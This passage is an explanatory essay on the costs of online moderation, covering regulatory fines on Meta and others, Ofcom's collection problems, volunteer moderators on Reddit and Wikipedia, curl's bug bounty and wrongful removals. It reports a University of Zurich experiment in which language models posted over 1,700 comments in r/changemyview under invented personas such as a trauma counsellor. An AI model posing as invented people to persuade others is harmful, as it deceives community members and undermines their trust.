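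Whether a fine outweighs Meta's income from scam advertisements depends heavily on its size. Suppose a quarter of the $7 billion a year from its riskiest scam advertisements comes from the EU, or $1.75 billion a year. A $12 billion fine every seven years would cancel that income. Fines the size of AliExpress's, about $629 million, would have to arrive every four months to do the same, but the investigation of Meta, which began in April 2024, took more than two and a half years to produce a preliminary finding.

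Under European Union law, a platform can avoid a fine by making binding commitments. Meta did so on the same day as the scam findings, agreeing to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). After Temu was fined, the EU approved its plan to change its practices, as Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports.

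Ofcom, the British regulator, has trouble collecting even small fines. Only two providers had paid, for a total of £135,000, or about 2 percent of the amount due, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter to Parliament by Griffiths (2026). Ofcom had concentrated on small but risky services, most of them abroad and without British assets to seize. It can't ask a court to block a site merely because the owner hasn't paid. In one typical case, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information.

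Griffiths expects larger companies to pay, because they usually have assets in Britain. Ofcom has so far relied on monitoring to deal with hate speech on X. By mid-October, X had submitted the first of its quarterly reports on how it handles user complaints about suspected hate and terror content, according to Ofcom (2026).

### Volunteers on Reddit and Wikipedia

Some platforms leave much of their moderation to people they don't pay. On Reddit, volunteers moderate thousands of communities, writing local rules and removing posts. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) used activity logs to estimate that these moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, their work was worth $3.4 million a year, or 2.8 percent of Reddit's 2019 revenue. The true figure is higher, because the logs miss much of the time moderators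 spend reading and discussing.

When subtle abuse becomes cheaper to write, these volunteers do part of the extra work, which doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators about machine-written posts for *"There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing"* (2023). The moderators worried about inaccurate answers and about losing the human contact that brought people to their communities. They had no reliable way to identify machine-written posts, so they looked for clues such as an odd style, which took time to check.

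Researchers linked to the University of Zurich used language models to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a community where people invite others to argue with their opinions. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The experiment ran for about four months from late 2024, and the moderators learned of it only when the researchers told them. The comments were polite and on topic, so a moderator reading them one at a time had little reason to remove them. Many members were angry at having been deceived.

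*AI Rules?*, by Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, examined more than 300,000 Reddit communities and found that the number with rules on AI content more than doubled in about a year, though most still had none. Writing a rule takes little effort, but volunteers still have to decide which posts break it.

Wikipedia faces the same problem with articles. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) estimated that about 5 percent of new English articles in August 2024 contained substantial machine-written text. An author can generate such an article in a minute, while an editor has to look up each reference to check that it exists and supports the claim.

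Deleting an article on Wikipedia normally takes a week of discussion. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could immediately delete machine-written pages with clear signs that nobody had checked them, such as a phrase addressed to the model's user or references to works that don't exist. This saves time on careless submissions but doesn't help with an article whose author removed the obvious signs. In March 2026, the editors adopted a broader ban that takes more judgement to enforce. It prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions such as basic copyediting.

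### curl's bug bounty

Small software projects can face similar costs even when senders have no abusive intent. The curl project maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. From 2019, the project paid rewards to people who found security flaws in the program. By July 2025, it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws, an average of about $1,100 each.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that month that about a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Only about 5 percent of submissions described a real security flaw, compared with more than 15 percent in earlier years. Three or four members of the seven-person security team looked at each report, and each spent half an hour to three hours on it.

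If three people each spend half an hour on every report, the team needs 10 hours to find one real flaw when 15 percent of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5 percent are. If a model writes a report for 10 cents and a successful one earns the sender $1,100, the sender breaks even with one success in 11,000 attempts.

curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. This removed the financial reason to send poor reports, but also a reason for skilled researchers to spend time on the project. A social platform can't easily copy the solution, because it doesn't pay its abusers and so can't stop paying them.

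Better models then improved the reports. In spring 2026, Stenberg said that the worthless reports had largely given way to a flood of good ones, which took him hours a day. These reports make curl safer, but they still take up a small team's time. They are easier to judge than subtle abuse, because a developer can test whether a flaw exists.

### The people under attack

The targets of abuse bear the harm most directly. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 41 percent of American adults said they had experienced online harassment, and 25 percent reported severe forms such as stalking or physical threats. The survey covered far more than subtle abuse and predates the spread of language models, so it can't be used to measure how much harm easily generated text has added.

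Bystanders are also routinely exposed to abuse. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a typical Twitter user in 2022 would have seen a hateful tweet about every two days in a feed sorted by time, and a violent one about every three weeks. These averages don't reflect the experience of someone who receives forty such messages in one morning.

Many targets of abuse respond by saying less. In a 2017 poll of women in eight countries, commissioned by Amnesty International, 23 percent said they had experienced online abuse or harassment at least once. Of those who had experienced it on social media, 76 percent said they had changed how they used the platforms, and 32 percent said they had stopped posting their opinions on certain subjects.

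A platform loses little income when this happens. Suppose the librarian brings in $200 a year in advertising, and it costs $24 to have three people review each of the forty messages. If the risk is that she closes her account for a year, the review pays for itself when it lowers that risk by at least 12 percentage points. If the risk is only that she stops posting, she would still see the advertisements, so the platform would have almost no financial reason to pay for the review, even though her neighbours would lose whatever she might have told them.

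### Whether more spending means more wrongful removals

Critics of stricter moderation argue that platforms already remove too much and a bigger effort would silence more people who have done nothing wrong. Meta made this case in January 2025, when it loosened several rules and limited automatic detection mainly to serious violations. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes.

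Meta's figures for the following quarter support part of the argument. The company reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States, but the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent. One would expect this tradeoff between mistaken enforcement and missed abuse when a company changes what its filters act on.

Platforms can also reduce wrongful removals by paying people to check them. In the earlier comparison, a model that wrongly removed 5 percent of harmless posts took down 1,528 of them along with 1,160 hateful ones. Checking all 2,688 removals by hand would cost about $1,600 at 60 cents each. If reviewers were right 90 percent of the time, they would restore 1,375 of the harmless posts, at a cost of about $1.17 per harmless post restored, and mistakenly restore 116 hateful ones. If they were right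 only 70 percent of the time, as they might be on subtle posts, they would restore 1,070 harmless posts and 348 hateful ones.

When a platform removes a post by mistake, the author usually stays on the site, so the loss may fall on the author and on people who wanted to read the post rather than on the platform. A company that considers only profit may therefore leave up too much abuse and also remove too many innocent posts.

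Fines that punish only missed abuse can increase wrongful removals, because the cheapest way for a platform to satisfy the regulator may be to lower its threshold for automatic removal instead of hiring people to read the doubtful cases. Tonneau and colleagues, who oppose removal without human review, suggest that platforms could also show posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. An author whose post is wrongly flagged then loses only part of the audience, but may find the mistake harder to notice and appeal.
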